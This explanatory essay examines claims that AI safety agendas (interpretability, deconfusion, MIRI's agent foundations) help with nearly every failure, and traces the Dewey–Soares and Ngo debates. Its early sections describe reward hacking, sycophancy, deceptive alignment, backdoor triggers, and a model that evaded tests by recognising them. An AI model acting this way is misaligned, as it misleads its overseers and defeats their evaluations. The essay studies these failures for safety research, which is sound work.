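# Claims that a research agenda helps with nearly every AI safety problem

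## What these claims say and what a mechanism would add

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. People in the field mostly work within a research agenda, a set of related questions whose stated purpose usually mentions one or more failure modes. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines a failure mode as a way a system might fail. Besides breakdowns, its examples include the use of AI to build weapons, where the system may do exactly what its user asked.

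Some AI safety research agendas address a single failure mode, while others are said to help with nearly all of them. People make this claim of broad relevance most often about interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained AI system), the general science of how such systems learn, and deconfusion, which tries to make a topic like agency clear enough to think about before anybody attempts a solution. The claim may well be true, but it often lacks a path to impact, also known as a theory of impact or theory of change, which is the series of steps that lead from a research result, through whoever uses it, to a failure made less likely. People in the field disagree about how much of that path a researcher should be able to give in advance, and about what to conclude when nobody can give it.

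### Neural networks and how they go wrong

Nearly all the AI systems at issue are neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to produce an output. The output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers find the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. Training is an automatic procedure that tries the network on examples, measures the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is first trained to predict text. Its developers then train it further, often by giving a numerical reward to answers that human raters prefer. The resulting system does well on whatever the developers measured, but they understand it rather poorly.

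Reward hacking happens when a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example in a test question in *Alignment Forecasting*. A student asks for help with a paper on climate change and says the help will be judged by the number of relevant references. A model that hacks this measure adds many references, whether or not they are relevant.

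Goals can also generalise wrongly when the measure is fine, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that learns to competently pursue a goal that happened to produce good results in training but produces bad ones in new situations. For example, a robot that practises fetching a red cup in rooms where the cup always stands by the window may learn to go to the window rather than to find the cup. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats deceptive alignment as an especially difficult case of this, in which the model has picked up a goal its developers did not intend and can also recognise that it is in training. It behaves well during training in order to keep that goal, and may act on it once it is in use.

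Two further failures are familiar to anyone who has used a chatbot. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces it to training on approval: where agreement reliably earns reward, further training amplifies agreement, whether or not the user is right. Hallucination is a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact, for instance an invented court case. *AI Deception* (2025), another survey, puts hallucination down to a lack of capability and prescribes better data and model design for it, whereas for deception it recommends adversarial testing and governance. (Whether hallucination or sycophancy can itself count as deception is a matter of dispute.)

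Misuse differs from all of these in that the bad intent is human. In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misuse as a user instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. They sort risks partly by who has the bad intent, because defending against a malicious person is quite different from defending against a malicious AI.

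Researchers draw the boundaries between these failures differently. Chen and colleagues list sycophancy and reward hacking separately among 16 failure modes, while *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) classifies sycophancy as a form of reward hacking. The claim that an agenda "helps with reward hacking" is therefore broader under the second classification, even when the research is the same.

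### Tools for looking inside

When a network processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, often called activations. Interpretability researchers study these activations. Those who work on mechanistic interpretability hope to use them to recover the algorithms the network runs, much as an engineer might work out a circuit diagram from a finished chip.

Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come up constantly. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity, which is a list of numbers, to detect some property. For example, they might collect the activity from a thousand honest answers and a thousand dishonest ones, train the classifier to tell the two sets apart, and then run it on new text. An SAE doesn't need labeled examples. Each number in the list usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so the SAE rewrites the whole list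 as a combination of parts from a much larger set, with only a few parts active at once. Researchers hope that each part will have a meaning a person can understand.

A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers add or subtract while the model runs to change its behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from the AI company Anthropic. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, but the model had become good at noticing when it was being tested. When a team subtracted a steering vector for that awareness, the rate of misbehaviour was roughly 8%.

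### The five parts of a full claim

A full claim that some research makes AI safer has five parts: the result, who uses it, what they do differently, which failure becomes less likely, and under what conditions this holds.

For example, engineers researching ice on roads establish that a bridge freezes before the road at either end because it has cold air above and below it. On cold evenings, the county's winter crew then sends the gritting lorry to the bridges first, and fewer cars skid on them. This works where the forecast comes a few hours ahead and the county has enough lorries, but it doesn't prevent crashes caused by drunk drivers.

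Without the steps in between, the claim is only that understanding how ice forms will make the roads safer. A council choosing between this research and new crash barriers cannot tell who would act on the finding, and would have no way of noticing if nobody ever did. The shorter claim may be just as true, and it even sounds like the better investment because it is no longer limited to bridges.

The steering case has the same five parts. The result is a direction in the model's activity that tracks its awareness of being tested. Anthropic's auditors use it by subtracting that direction when they run their tests. This makes it less likely that a model is released with bad behaviour the tests missed. As for conditions, the subtraction only partly removed the awareness, so the true rate may not be 8%.

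Spelling out the steps makes a claim look weaker. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, observe that a theory of change is weaker the more assumptions it needs. If four steps each have an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. A claim that omits the intermediate steps still depends on them, because somebody has to pick up the result and use it. Comparisons will thus tend to favour bare claims over detailed ones, even though leaving out the steps doesn't make a claim more likely to be true.

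The conditions deserve as much care as the steps because they differ from one use to another. *Impact stories for model internals*, which grew out of a 2023 workshop, lists 11 ways that work on model internals might reduce risk. For each, it discusses how much human understanding the use requires, how complete the explanation must be, and whether a method that ignores the internals would do as well. A rough method is useful if it finds a dangerous capability, but showing that a model has no such capability requires an extremely thorough search. The same tool can therefore be ready for one purpose and years away from being ready for another, and the claim that "interpretability helps with auditing" doesn't specify which purpose is meant.

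Hendrycks and Mazeika object to using a form like this to require that every piece of work show a direct link to a failure mode. They think this is simplistic, because accidents in complex systems rarely come from a single chain of causes. Research may instead help by making safety features cheaper or by improving the habits of the people who build the systems. Their objection seems right, and the five parts can accommodate it, since the user may be a regulator or a whole profession and the change may be a new habit. Their own impact sheet still has researchers answer separate questions about direct and diffuse effects and describe a future scenario in which the work would matter.

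### Breadth is one thing, vagueness another

None of this is an objection to broad agendas as such. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a problem more important if it influences many failure modes. Their running example is anomaly detection, the automatic flagging of unusual behaviour. It could help with misuse, unintended goals and collusion between AI systems, in each case because it alerts operators that something is wrong, so they can step in early. Hendrycks and Mazeika also say that for a danger people already know how to describe, a detector trained on examples of it may work better.

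Alignment forecasting is a newer case. Chen and colleagues built a system that reads a set of training data and estimates how likely training on it is to make each of 16 failure modes more common. Developers could then remove the offending examples before training. Given one case in which a failure emerged and one in which it did not, the system ranked the two correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when Chen and colleagues used its signals to filter a real collection of conversations, the resulting models mostly did better on multiple-choice tests of alignment, while an audit of their open-ended behaviour found little advantage. The claim is very broad, but it is still possible to identify filtering as the step that needs work.

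A claim to help with only one problem can also be vague. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue of agendas, gives each one a short theory of change. It lists one small agenda, on how people learn, under a single problem (goals that generalise wrongly). The theory is that humans learn trust and honesty, and maybe future AI systems could too if researchers understood how humans do it. The entry doesn't specify who would build what with that understanding.

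| | Path stated | Path not stated |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad** | Anomaly detection, as Hendrycks and Mazeika describe it: an alarm reports odd behaviour and operators step in before harm spreads | Highly reliable agent design, as Rice and Manheim found it: a deeper understanding of agency will help to align AI systems |
| **Narrow** | Monitoring for misuse, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues describe it: a classifier flags a dangerous request and the developer restricts the user's access | Research on human learning, as Arb Research summarises it: find out how people acquire honesty, and future AI might acquire it too |

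Highly reliable agent design, the table's example of a broad case without a path, is work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, on principled accounts of reasoning and decision-making. It is MIRI's main example of deconfusion. Rice and Manheim wrote that the specific way in which this work helps "has been vague", and then set out four different arguments for it, so an agenda can move out of the cell where a critic finds it. Arb Research's entry on SAEs goes straight from a principled way to split up a model's activity to identifying "deception and other misbehaviors", with only an arrow in between. But the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the missing steps may be the fault of the summary.

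### When the label does the work

A label can also hide the gap between a result and a failure. Label inflation means describing work with a broader or more serious term than its subject warrants. Suppose a team measures how often a model gives in when a user insists on a wrong answer, and calls the paper a study of deception. Readers will connect it with models that mislead their overseers in pursuit of a goal. The experiment may turn out to be relevant to such models, but calling it deception implies a link that no result has shown.

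Writers can easily stretch the terms even when they aren't trying to impress. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses "deceptive alignment" for models trained to behave well until a trigger appears and then do what an attacker specified. In the stricter sense, the model has a goal of its own to protect, whereas here the attacker supplied the behaviour. Hendrycks and Mazeika handle a similar case more carefully by stating the condition their ambitious description depends on. In a worked sheet on a method for finding such planted triggers, known as trojans, they present trojans as a small-scale stand-in for hidden behaviour in future systems, but add that the work could prove irrelevant if real hidden behaviour looks very different.

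"Truthfulness" is a more ambiguous label, because a model can become more truthful by knowing more, by judging better how sure to be, or by being more honest about what it knows. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that the first is ordinary progress in capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests) and found that many of the scores correlate closely with general capability, so a developer could report a more capable model as a safer one.

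Rice and Manheim note that the claim that an agenda produces some value is easy to defend but doesn't help funders choose between agendas. Hiring also depends on judgements about which agendas to pursue. Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers worked on SAEs in 2025, and 10 to 50 on detectors for lies and deception. The essay *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future* suggests that researchers picking a project ask how the work would lead to its intended outcome, and warns that sometimes it wouldn't.

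The most harmful mistake is probably to think that a risk is covered when it is not. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems*, a companion page to Arb's catalogue, counts the agendas that address each of 13 alignment problems. It lists 29 for goals that generalise wrongly, 26 for a superintelligent system fooling its human supervisors, and none for the possibility that any adequate plan may be too complex for people to check. The counts are based on tags that are the reviewers' best guesses, and the SAE agenda is tagged with both of the first two problems. The counts would be the same even if none of the agendas had a path that worked, so someone using them to find neglected problems could wrongly pass over the first two.

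## The case for deconfusion

Deconfusion requires more patience than most agendas, because its defenders openly say that the early results have no practical use. The term comes from MIRI, and Nate Soares, then its executive director, explained it in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018). In his sense, researchers deconfuse a subject when they make it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

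Soares uses infinity as an example. A ten-year-old who hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity may try subtracting infinity from both sides, which leaves 8 equal to 0. Soares was in this position as a child, and he thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off. By the age of 20 he could reason about infinity properly, because he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and other mathematicians had since worked out. Those concepts make the mistake easy to see. Taking all the counting numbers away from the counting numbers leaves nothing, but taking away only those above 8, also an infinite set, leaves eight numbers. Infinity minus infinity has no single answer, so the subtraction isn't allowed.

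Soares could benefit from Cantor's work without being as clever as Cantor, and this is much of the appeal of deconfusion. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electrical and magnetic effects, guided by an intuition that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and put its content into a few equations that other physicists could use. Soares compared most of MIRI's research at the time to Faraday's notebooks, at best, and did not expect practical scientists to read it until somebody had condensed it as Maxwell had condensed Faraday's.

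He also gives an example from AI safety. In 1998, by his account, even people who are now serious thinkers about AI risk said things like "we could just unplug it", or that the economy was already superintelligent. Now a teenager can avoid those mistakes by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Soares believes that machine learning scientists began to take the risk seriously only after its proponents had become clear enough to answer objections. This is nearly a complete path to impact, in which clearer concepts led to better arguments, which changed scientists' minds about what to worry about. But the impact was to persuade people that there is a problem, and MIRI wanted deconfusion to help solve it.

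### Naming the problem before solving it

Soares argues for doing this work early because people can build intelligence without understanding it. Evolution produced human brains without any understanding, by favouring whatever left more offspring, but the people it produced use birth control. Soares fears that training will likewise give developers a very capable system whose goals differ from the ones they trained it for. He doubts that they can prevent this while words like "optimization" and "aiming" remain so vague.

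To show how vague the alignment problem still is, Soares tries to state one piece of it and gets stuck. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reasons only about a board, so nobody needs to worry about it taking over the world, however much computing power it has. Some dangers seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. It can't require correct physics, since ancient humans reasoned about the real world without it. If it means containing a small model of the whole of reality, it is hard to say why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard does not. A developer who wanted to test whether a system had crossed this line would not know what to test for. This is what Soares means when he says that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". He also expects the naming to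 take a long time, because some confusions can clear up only after others have.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, illustrated the idea in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world that has aircraft but not calculus or Newtonian physics. Beth, who works at an institute for the mathematics of rocketry, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't get there. Alfonso doesn't see why she studies an imaginary cannonball, fired so fast that it circles the Earth forever, when nobody plans to travel by cannon. Beth answers that anyone who knew how to steer a rocket to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy. Since nobody can solve it, she thinks that they must all be missing something basic, and that an ideal cannonball above a perfectly round, airless Earth might be simple enough to show what it is.

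This explains a habit of MIRI's researchers that puzzles outsiders. They pick a problem because people who understood minds could solve it, even though they don't expect an AI to fail in the way the problem describes.

The analogy makes MIRI's view of its situation vivid but gives little reason to think the view is correct. *An Extended Rocket Alignment Analogy* adds that Newton's mechanics would have been useful for reaching the Moon but not sufficient, because engineers had to solve numerous other problems, many of them at least as hard. Rocket engineers could also test their rockets and learn from the crashes, whereas MIRI thinks there may be no second attempt with a superhuman AI.

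### The exchange between Dewey and Soares

In those years MIRI's main work on deconfusion was highly reliable agent design (HRAD), and the most careful outside assessment of it came from a funder. Daniel Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017) lists some of HRAD's parts, including a theory of learning for an agent that is part of the world it learns about and a theory of decision-making for agents that others can copy or predict. Ideally the parts would combine into a full description of an AI system that pursues a goal, leaving aside whether any computer could run it fast enough.

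Dewey led the work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker. He and others there spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for HRAD, partly in conversation with MIRI. The detailed versions persuaded few of his colleagues and did not seem to capture what MIRI believed, so he turned to a simpler one. The simple case is that advanced AI will have a huge impact, and past some point people may be unable to intervene. On this view, designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so somebody should work out that account first. Dewey observed that this case does not depend on any specific failure mode or on tying one to a particular HRAD problem. Its appeal is that deep understanding might protect against problems nobody has thought of.

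Soares replied in the comments that this was a decent summary, with some corrections. He didn't think an AI's code had to be free of bugs, and he expected most serious flaws to produce a system that simply didn't work. He worried about early choices that look small but are very hard to undo. For example, the designers of the programming language C decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs have had security holes because of it ever since. He also wanted less emphasis on unforeseen problems. MIRI often thought about failures that were easy to foresee, he wrote, but it chose to work on basic problems whose solutions would help with many of them at once.

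His example was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too long to work out. Suppose you know a method for computing pi but haven't computed its quadrillionth digit. A sensible person would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from the definition of pi. It requires a probability of 100% for the correct digit and 0% for the others, as if the reasoner had already done every calculation, which no real reasoner, including any AI, has done.

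In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a theory that fills this gap. It treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a bet on it. The prices are acceptable if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The method is far too slow to use, but Soares was excited because a few years earlier nobody could have written down any theory of this kind.

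Soares said that MIRI had no concrete failure in mind that would result from developers not understanding logical uncertainty. Any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will have to handle logical uncertainty, and he expected that broadly understanding how a system reasons would be important for keeping its internal processes aligned with its operators' goals. Without that understanding, designers would have to rely more on guesswork and trial and error.

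Dewey replied that MIRI sounded as if it was explicitly not using concrete failures to decide what to work on. He asked for an example of a foreseeable failure that some HRAD topic addressed. Soares listed several kinds of failure that influenced all of MIRI's research decisions: a system might settle on extreme solutions, it might optimise a quantity that matches what people want while the system is weak but not once it is strong, or it might have an incentive to mislead its programmers. He expected HRAD to help with these "in a gestalt way", meaning that a better general understanding of AI would make each of them easier to deal with. He added that MIRI would have had different priorities if it had expected very different failures.

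That last remark is a real commitment, because it implies that some other list of failures would have led MIRI to drop logical uncertainty, though Soares did not say which list. He identifies the result, the people who would use it and several failures it should make less likely, but he doesn't say what those people would do differently once they understood logical uncertainty. Soares would presumably reply that nobody in 1700 could have said what engineers would do with calculus-based mechanics either, and that asking for this step too early rules out the research.

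### Dewey's estimates

Dewey estimated a roughly 20% chance that mature HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI around the time that anyone could first build advanced AI, assuming relatively little other alignment research took place. When he allowed for other research, his estimate fell to about 10%, and he thought the lower figure should guide decisions.

He mainly doubted whether the theory would ever apply to a real system. He could find no case where a complete set of axioms for good reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in an actual AI. The closest existing work was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but MIRI was hoping for a much greater benefit than that. He also suspected that the approximations needed to run such a theory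 on a real computer would lose the properties that made it attractive. Soares answered that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. He preferred Bayes, Shannon and Turing as precedents, since engineers did end up using their basic theory.

Dewey also took it as a bad sign that so few AI researchers were enthusiastic about HRAD. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers and saw little potential for them to reduce risk compared with other technical work. Dewey acknowledged that this evidence was imperfect, because he was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a major step forward in philosophy even though few philosophers advocated it. A commenter added that all four technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it,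 so they might share a blind spot. Another replied that one of the four, Paul Christiano, had started out on MIRI's approach and knew it as well as anybody outside MIRI.

Christiano's own alternative brought the estimate down to 10%. In it, developers train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If each step has human approval, a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of approved steps. Dewey thought this approach suited existing methods much better. He also expected that if a lack of basic understanding did leave dangerous gaps, some would show up in weaker systems, early enough for researchers to notice that they needed something like HRAD. He made an exception for failures that appear only once a system is very capable, such as when a system behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave.

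One critic objected that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano accepted that his plan would turn out to have further problems. But he said he was already writing code that others could criticise, and that many of the difficulties in his plan would appear in MIRI's once it became equally concrete. The detail in Christiano's plan seems to have again given critics more to attack, while also giving Dewey more reason to believe in it.

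Dewey wrote that much of his confidence in HRAD's applicability came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the machine learning of 2017. The leading systems of 2026 are still neural networks trained on large amounts of data, so by his own reasoning that confidence should probably be lower now. Training on human approval has also become standard, although mostly in a cruder form than he had in mind, and it has led to sycophancy.

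Even at 10%, Dewey was excited to support some HRAD work. It did less than other safety research to attract new people to the field, which he expected to be the main value of Open Philanthropy's grants. But few other funders would pay for it, so if HRAD turned out to matter, a grant would have made a real difference. He wanted enough of the work to continue that people would find out if he was wrong. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

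### Four arguments under one name

Part of the difficulty was that people supported HRAD for different reasons and did not always say which they meant. Rice and Manheim separated these reasons into four cases.

| Case | What HRAD has to produce | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight that is relevant to safety | The insight may advance AI capabilities more than safety |
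| Deconfusion | Much less confusion about agency, with or without a final theory | Other research reduces confusion too |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an aligned AI from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict how any AI will behave | Even an exact theory may not help to align real systems |

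Apart from incidental utility, these are arguments that HRAD is the most important safety research there is, and that alignment is hopeless without it.

Prediction requires a far stronger theory than precise specification does. Rice and Manheim write P(x) for the statement that people can satisfactorily understand and predict how an AI system x will act. Precise specification requires a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one advanced system (∃x P(x)), which developers could then build. Prediction requires a theory that makes P(x) true for every system (∀x P(x)), including neural networks whose inner workings nobody understands.

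This distinction has become more important since companies settled on neural networks. A theory that yields one well-understood design is useful only if somebody builds that design, which would have to compete with systems that already work. A theory that covers every system would apply to those systems directly. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who promised such a theory, but they did find an independent researcher, John Wentworth, who was working towards one. He had in mind something like statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict the behaviour of a gas without following each molecule.

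Rice and Manheim also reduce the debate to a formula. HRAD is promising if

S ∧ ¬M ∧ (I ∨ (F ∧ H) ∨ P)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". S is the statement that AI safety matters, and M that safety research on machine learning is likely to succeed. I says that even an imprecise theory of rationality would help to align AI. F says that researchers can find a precise theory, and H that it would help. P says that they can find a theory that predicts arbitrary agents.

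The formula depends heavily on ¬M, which is not about HRAD, and Dewey's estimate fell by half at this point. The formula also makes the part in brackets look more likely to hold than it is. Having three alternatives normally improves the odds, but all three depend on advanced AI being the sort of thing that a theory of rational agents describes. If one of them fails for that reason, the others probably will too.

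Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that HRAD is two levels away from the systems it is supposed to help with. It would first have to improve people's understanding of machine learning, which would then have to improve the safety of an advanced AI. Precise theories, like those in physics, can support conclusions two or more levels away, but imprecise ones, which are more like analogies, are reliable for one level at most. Shah expects MIRI's theories always to be imprecise. He does not object to deconfusion that is only one level away, and he considers it important that people stopped believing they could simply unplug a dangerous AI. His objection therefore applies to logical uncertainty but not to Soares's best example.

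The discussion under Dewey's post contains a partial answer. Programs that run several processes at once are hard to get right, because the processes may change the same data at the same moment or wait for each other forever. Computer scientists developed temporal logic to state requirements exactly, for instance that a process which asks for a resource will eventually get it. Engineers can use the logic to check that a program meets this requirement, even though the logic doesn't describe the whole program. HRAD might likewise supply exact requirements for part of an AI's design. This is a much better path to impact than general understanding, because it specifies who would use the theory and for what. But it works only if engineers can identify the part of the system that the requirement is about, which they can do in a program that people wrote but mostly cannot yet do in a neural network.

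### Whether deconfusion can fail

Some alignment researchers complain that the word "deconfusion" protects theories from falsification. If a result has no application, its supporters can say that they only wanted to be less confused, and nobody else can judge how much less confused they are. The same critics say that many standard ideas about alignment make no testable predictions until AI has begun to take off.

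Soares had conceded part of this in advance, writing that for now people would have to recognise deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. In the same post he announced that MIRI would keep most new results private by default, partly for fear that they would speed up AI capabilities. One drawback he listed was that donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.

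Defenders can answer that making ideas precise exposes them to refutation. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Beth complains about people who bring her elaborate rocket designs and, when she explains why a rocket might miss the Moon, reply that theirs won't. Their ideas are too vague for anyone to prove wrong. She wants mathematics so that one person can say what a design will do and another can show that it won't. Logical induction meets this standard because it is a definition with proofs, and anyone who can follow them can look for a mistake. But this answer is incomplete, because the proofs establish only that MIRI solved its own problem, not that solving it helps anyone align an AI.

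Dewey had said he would be more confident if somebody used a theory of this kind to explain or fix a problem in an existing AI. A commenter on his post suggested trying this on AlphaGo. The best move in Go follows from the rules but takes far too long to compute, so AlphaGo always works under logical uncertainty. A defender can decline this test because Soares never promised practical results so early. That reply is reasonable for some years but gets weaker with time.

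The complaint also has to account for a programme of deconfusion that MIRI's leaders declared a failure. In 2017 they began new research directions that used software to test their intuitions. The most ambitious goal was a new foundation for building AI, as an alternative to the way developers train neural networks. Soares wrote in 2018 that nobody at MIRI expected this research to stall soon, and that some of them hoped it would lead to progress on the whole list of basic alignment problems. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he reported that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

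Their judgement shows that a deconfusion programme can lose the support of its own authors. Soares could not tell whether they had done the work badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They stopped partly because the work was slow and they thought advanced AI might arrive first. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. Their judgement did not cover the older mathematical work on agents, which continued.

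### MIRI's change of course

By 2024 MIRI no longer put research first. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that policy and communications would probably take priority, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than humans. He said that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress on alignment relative to what was necessary. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave the same two reasons for the change: more pessimism about solving alignment in time, and more hope that governments might agree to stop.

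One staff member disagreed in a note to Bourgon's post, and thought that research was still MIRI's greater strength and that its experience with the theory of agents could help produce frameworks for safety standards. Regulators would then be definite users of the theory, which the original case for HRAD lacked.

MIRI (2024) announced in June that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave to work independently. (Agent foundations is the more common name for HRAD-style research.) A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked why MIRI would stop sponsoring the research it wanted to buy time for. A MIRI employee, speaking only for themselves in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called the team "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. The team could have had this influence without making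 any AI system safer.

### The dispute in 2026

The argument resumed on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, by which time capable AI systems were in wide use. A researcher who had moved into agent foundations two years earlier called the field the only part of alignment research that consistently looks for new scientific concepts. He argued that alignment needs ideas that will hold for systems nobody has yet built, and that scientific theories sometimes do hold in situations nobody has yet seen. He also thought Open Philanthropy had been wrong to let the tastes of mainstream AI researchers limit MIRI's funding. This criticism is only partly fair to Dewey, who gave most weight to technical advisers who he thought understood why alignment matters.

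Some of the resistance came from inside the field. An early contributor, whose work led to a well-known result on cooperation between programs, said that he saw little connection between agent foundations and the alignment of the AIs that companies are developing now. He valued agent foundations as an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy. Another participant doubted that something as complicated as intelligence would ever have a theory like those in physics, and suspected that any such theory would need absurd simplifications. A researcher replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin, and that very few researchers have seriously tried to find a theory of intelligence. This reply shows that the sceptic might be wrong but gives no evidence that he is, and the researcher granted that nobody has found a simple theory for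 some subjects.

Others asked why a deep theory of intelligence would help safety more than it helped people build stronger AI. Soares had raised the same problem in 2018 with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of the possible error in a calculation, gives engineers safer results but not faster ones, while probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Soares could not predict whether a successful theory of alignment would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. The defender of agent foundations admitted in 2026 that he still had to explain why he expected it to favour safety. Because the effects of such a theory are hard to predict, it is difficult to rule out harms as well as to name benefits in advance.

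The best evidence that conceptual work bears on today's models may be experimenters' vocabulary. One participant pointed out that ideas such as deception by a trained model came more from theoretical safety research than from mainstream machine learning. Garrabrant was one of the five people who introduced the term "deceptive alignment" in 2019, and researchers now design experiments to look for it in real networks, so we can identify who uses the idea and how it changes their work. But the idea came from thinking about how training could produce a system with goals of its own, which is only one level away from the networks themselves. The example therefore supports the kind of deconfusion that Shah already accepted, but leaves the case for logical uncertainty about as strong as Dewey judged it to be.

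## The case for studying neural networks as basic science

A result about how neural networks learn is only one level away from the systems people worry about, so this kind of research avoids Shah's objection to agent foundations. Researchers can also test a theory's predictions by training a small network in an afternoon. But supporters of this research often can't say which failure mode a given result will prevent. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that nobody should expect them to.

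### Ngo's argument and the replies

Ngo was responding to Charbel-Raphaël's (2023) essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which considered 20 ways interpretability might reduce risk and rejected most of them. Ngo thought this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because big breakthroughs create possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. He asked readers to imagine someone describing the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo trying to justify astronomy by its practical value. He thought alignment researchers work backward too much from the outcome they want, and should also work forward from wherever experiments give useful feedback. He considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), and wrote that "this by itself is sufficient to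 recommend it".

Galileo is an awkward example for Ngo's argument because he did try to justify astronomy by its practical value. After discovering Jupiter's moons, he spent years offering Spain, and later the Dutch, a way to find longitude by timing the moons' eclipses, and mapmakers used the method on land later in the century. Electricity is a better example. Still, the argument only requires that a discovery's largest uses can't be foreseen, and a scientist who can name one modest use may well miss those.

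Charbel-Raphaël answered that the argument "proves too much", since the uses of any breakthrough are hard to foresee and the same reasoning would recommend research on almost anything. He thought the only way to judge a research direction was to look at its particular difficulties, its possible harms and the alternatives. Ngo replied that people hoping for a fundamental breakthrough should look for deep problems that produce fascinating phenomena, especially where they can get rapid feedback from reality. If those criteria weren't specific enough, he said, Charbel-Raphaël's standard would have ruled out almost all the great science of the past.

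These criteria exclude a lot of research, probably including most of MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, where experiments were of little use. But fruit-fly genetics meets them easily. Rapid feedback shows researchers whether they are right about their subject, but they need a separate reason to think the subject matters for safety. Ngo's reason was that safety by design comes from understanding what goes on inside the networks.

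Another commenter called this equivocation, because some facts about a network's insides are crucial to its safety and many more are irrelevant, so "understanding networks" can mean learning a great deal without learning anything that helps. The commenter compared the argument to advising a manufacturer who wants cheap superconductors to find out how superconductivity works. Physicists might not find a satisfactory theory, and even a satisfactory theory might not lead to an affordable material. Someone else might find such a material first by trying out compounds.

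Another critic accused Ngo of defending the easy claim that understanding would be valuable, when people disagreed about whether current research was producing any. This critic had heard similar hopes for more than seven years and thought there had been too few successes for the effort, but acknowledged that a slow start was to be expected on Ngo's view. Ngo complained that many of the objections took the form "I don't see how this would help", when nobody can see how until somebody invents the technique. He is right about that, but people would also be unable to see how the research would help if it were never going to lead to a useful technique.

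Both sides conceded some points. Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability. In a later review of his own essay, Charbel-Raphaël wrote that scientific understanding of models had "genuine value that I was dismissing", though he still wanted people to ask exactly how any large agenda would help.

### What training finds

A large network could learn an enormous number of solutions that fit its training data, and many of them would behave badly on new inputs. A science of deep learning would explain which of these solutions training finds. Two of the candidate theories show what such an explanation might look like.

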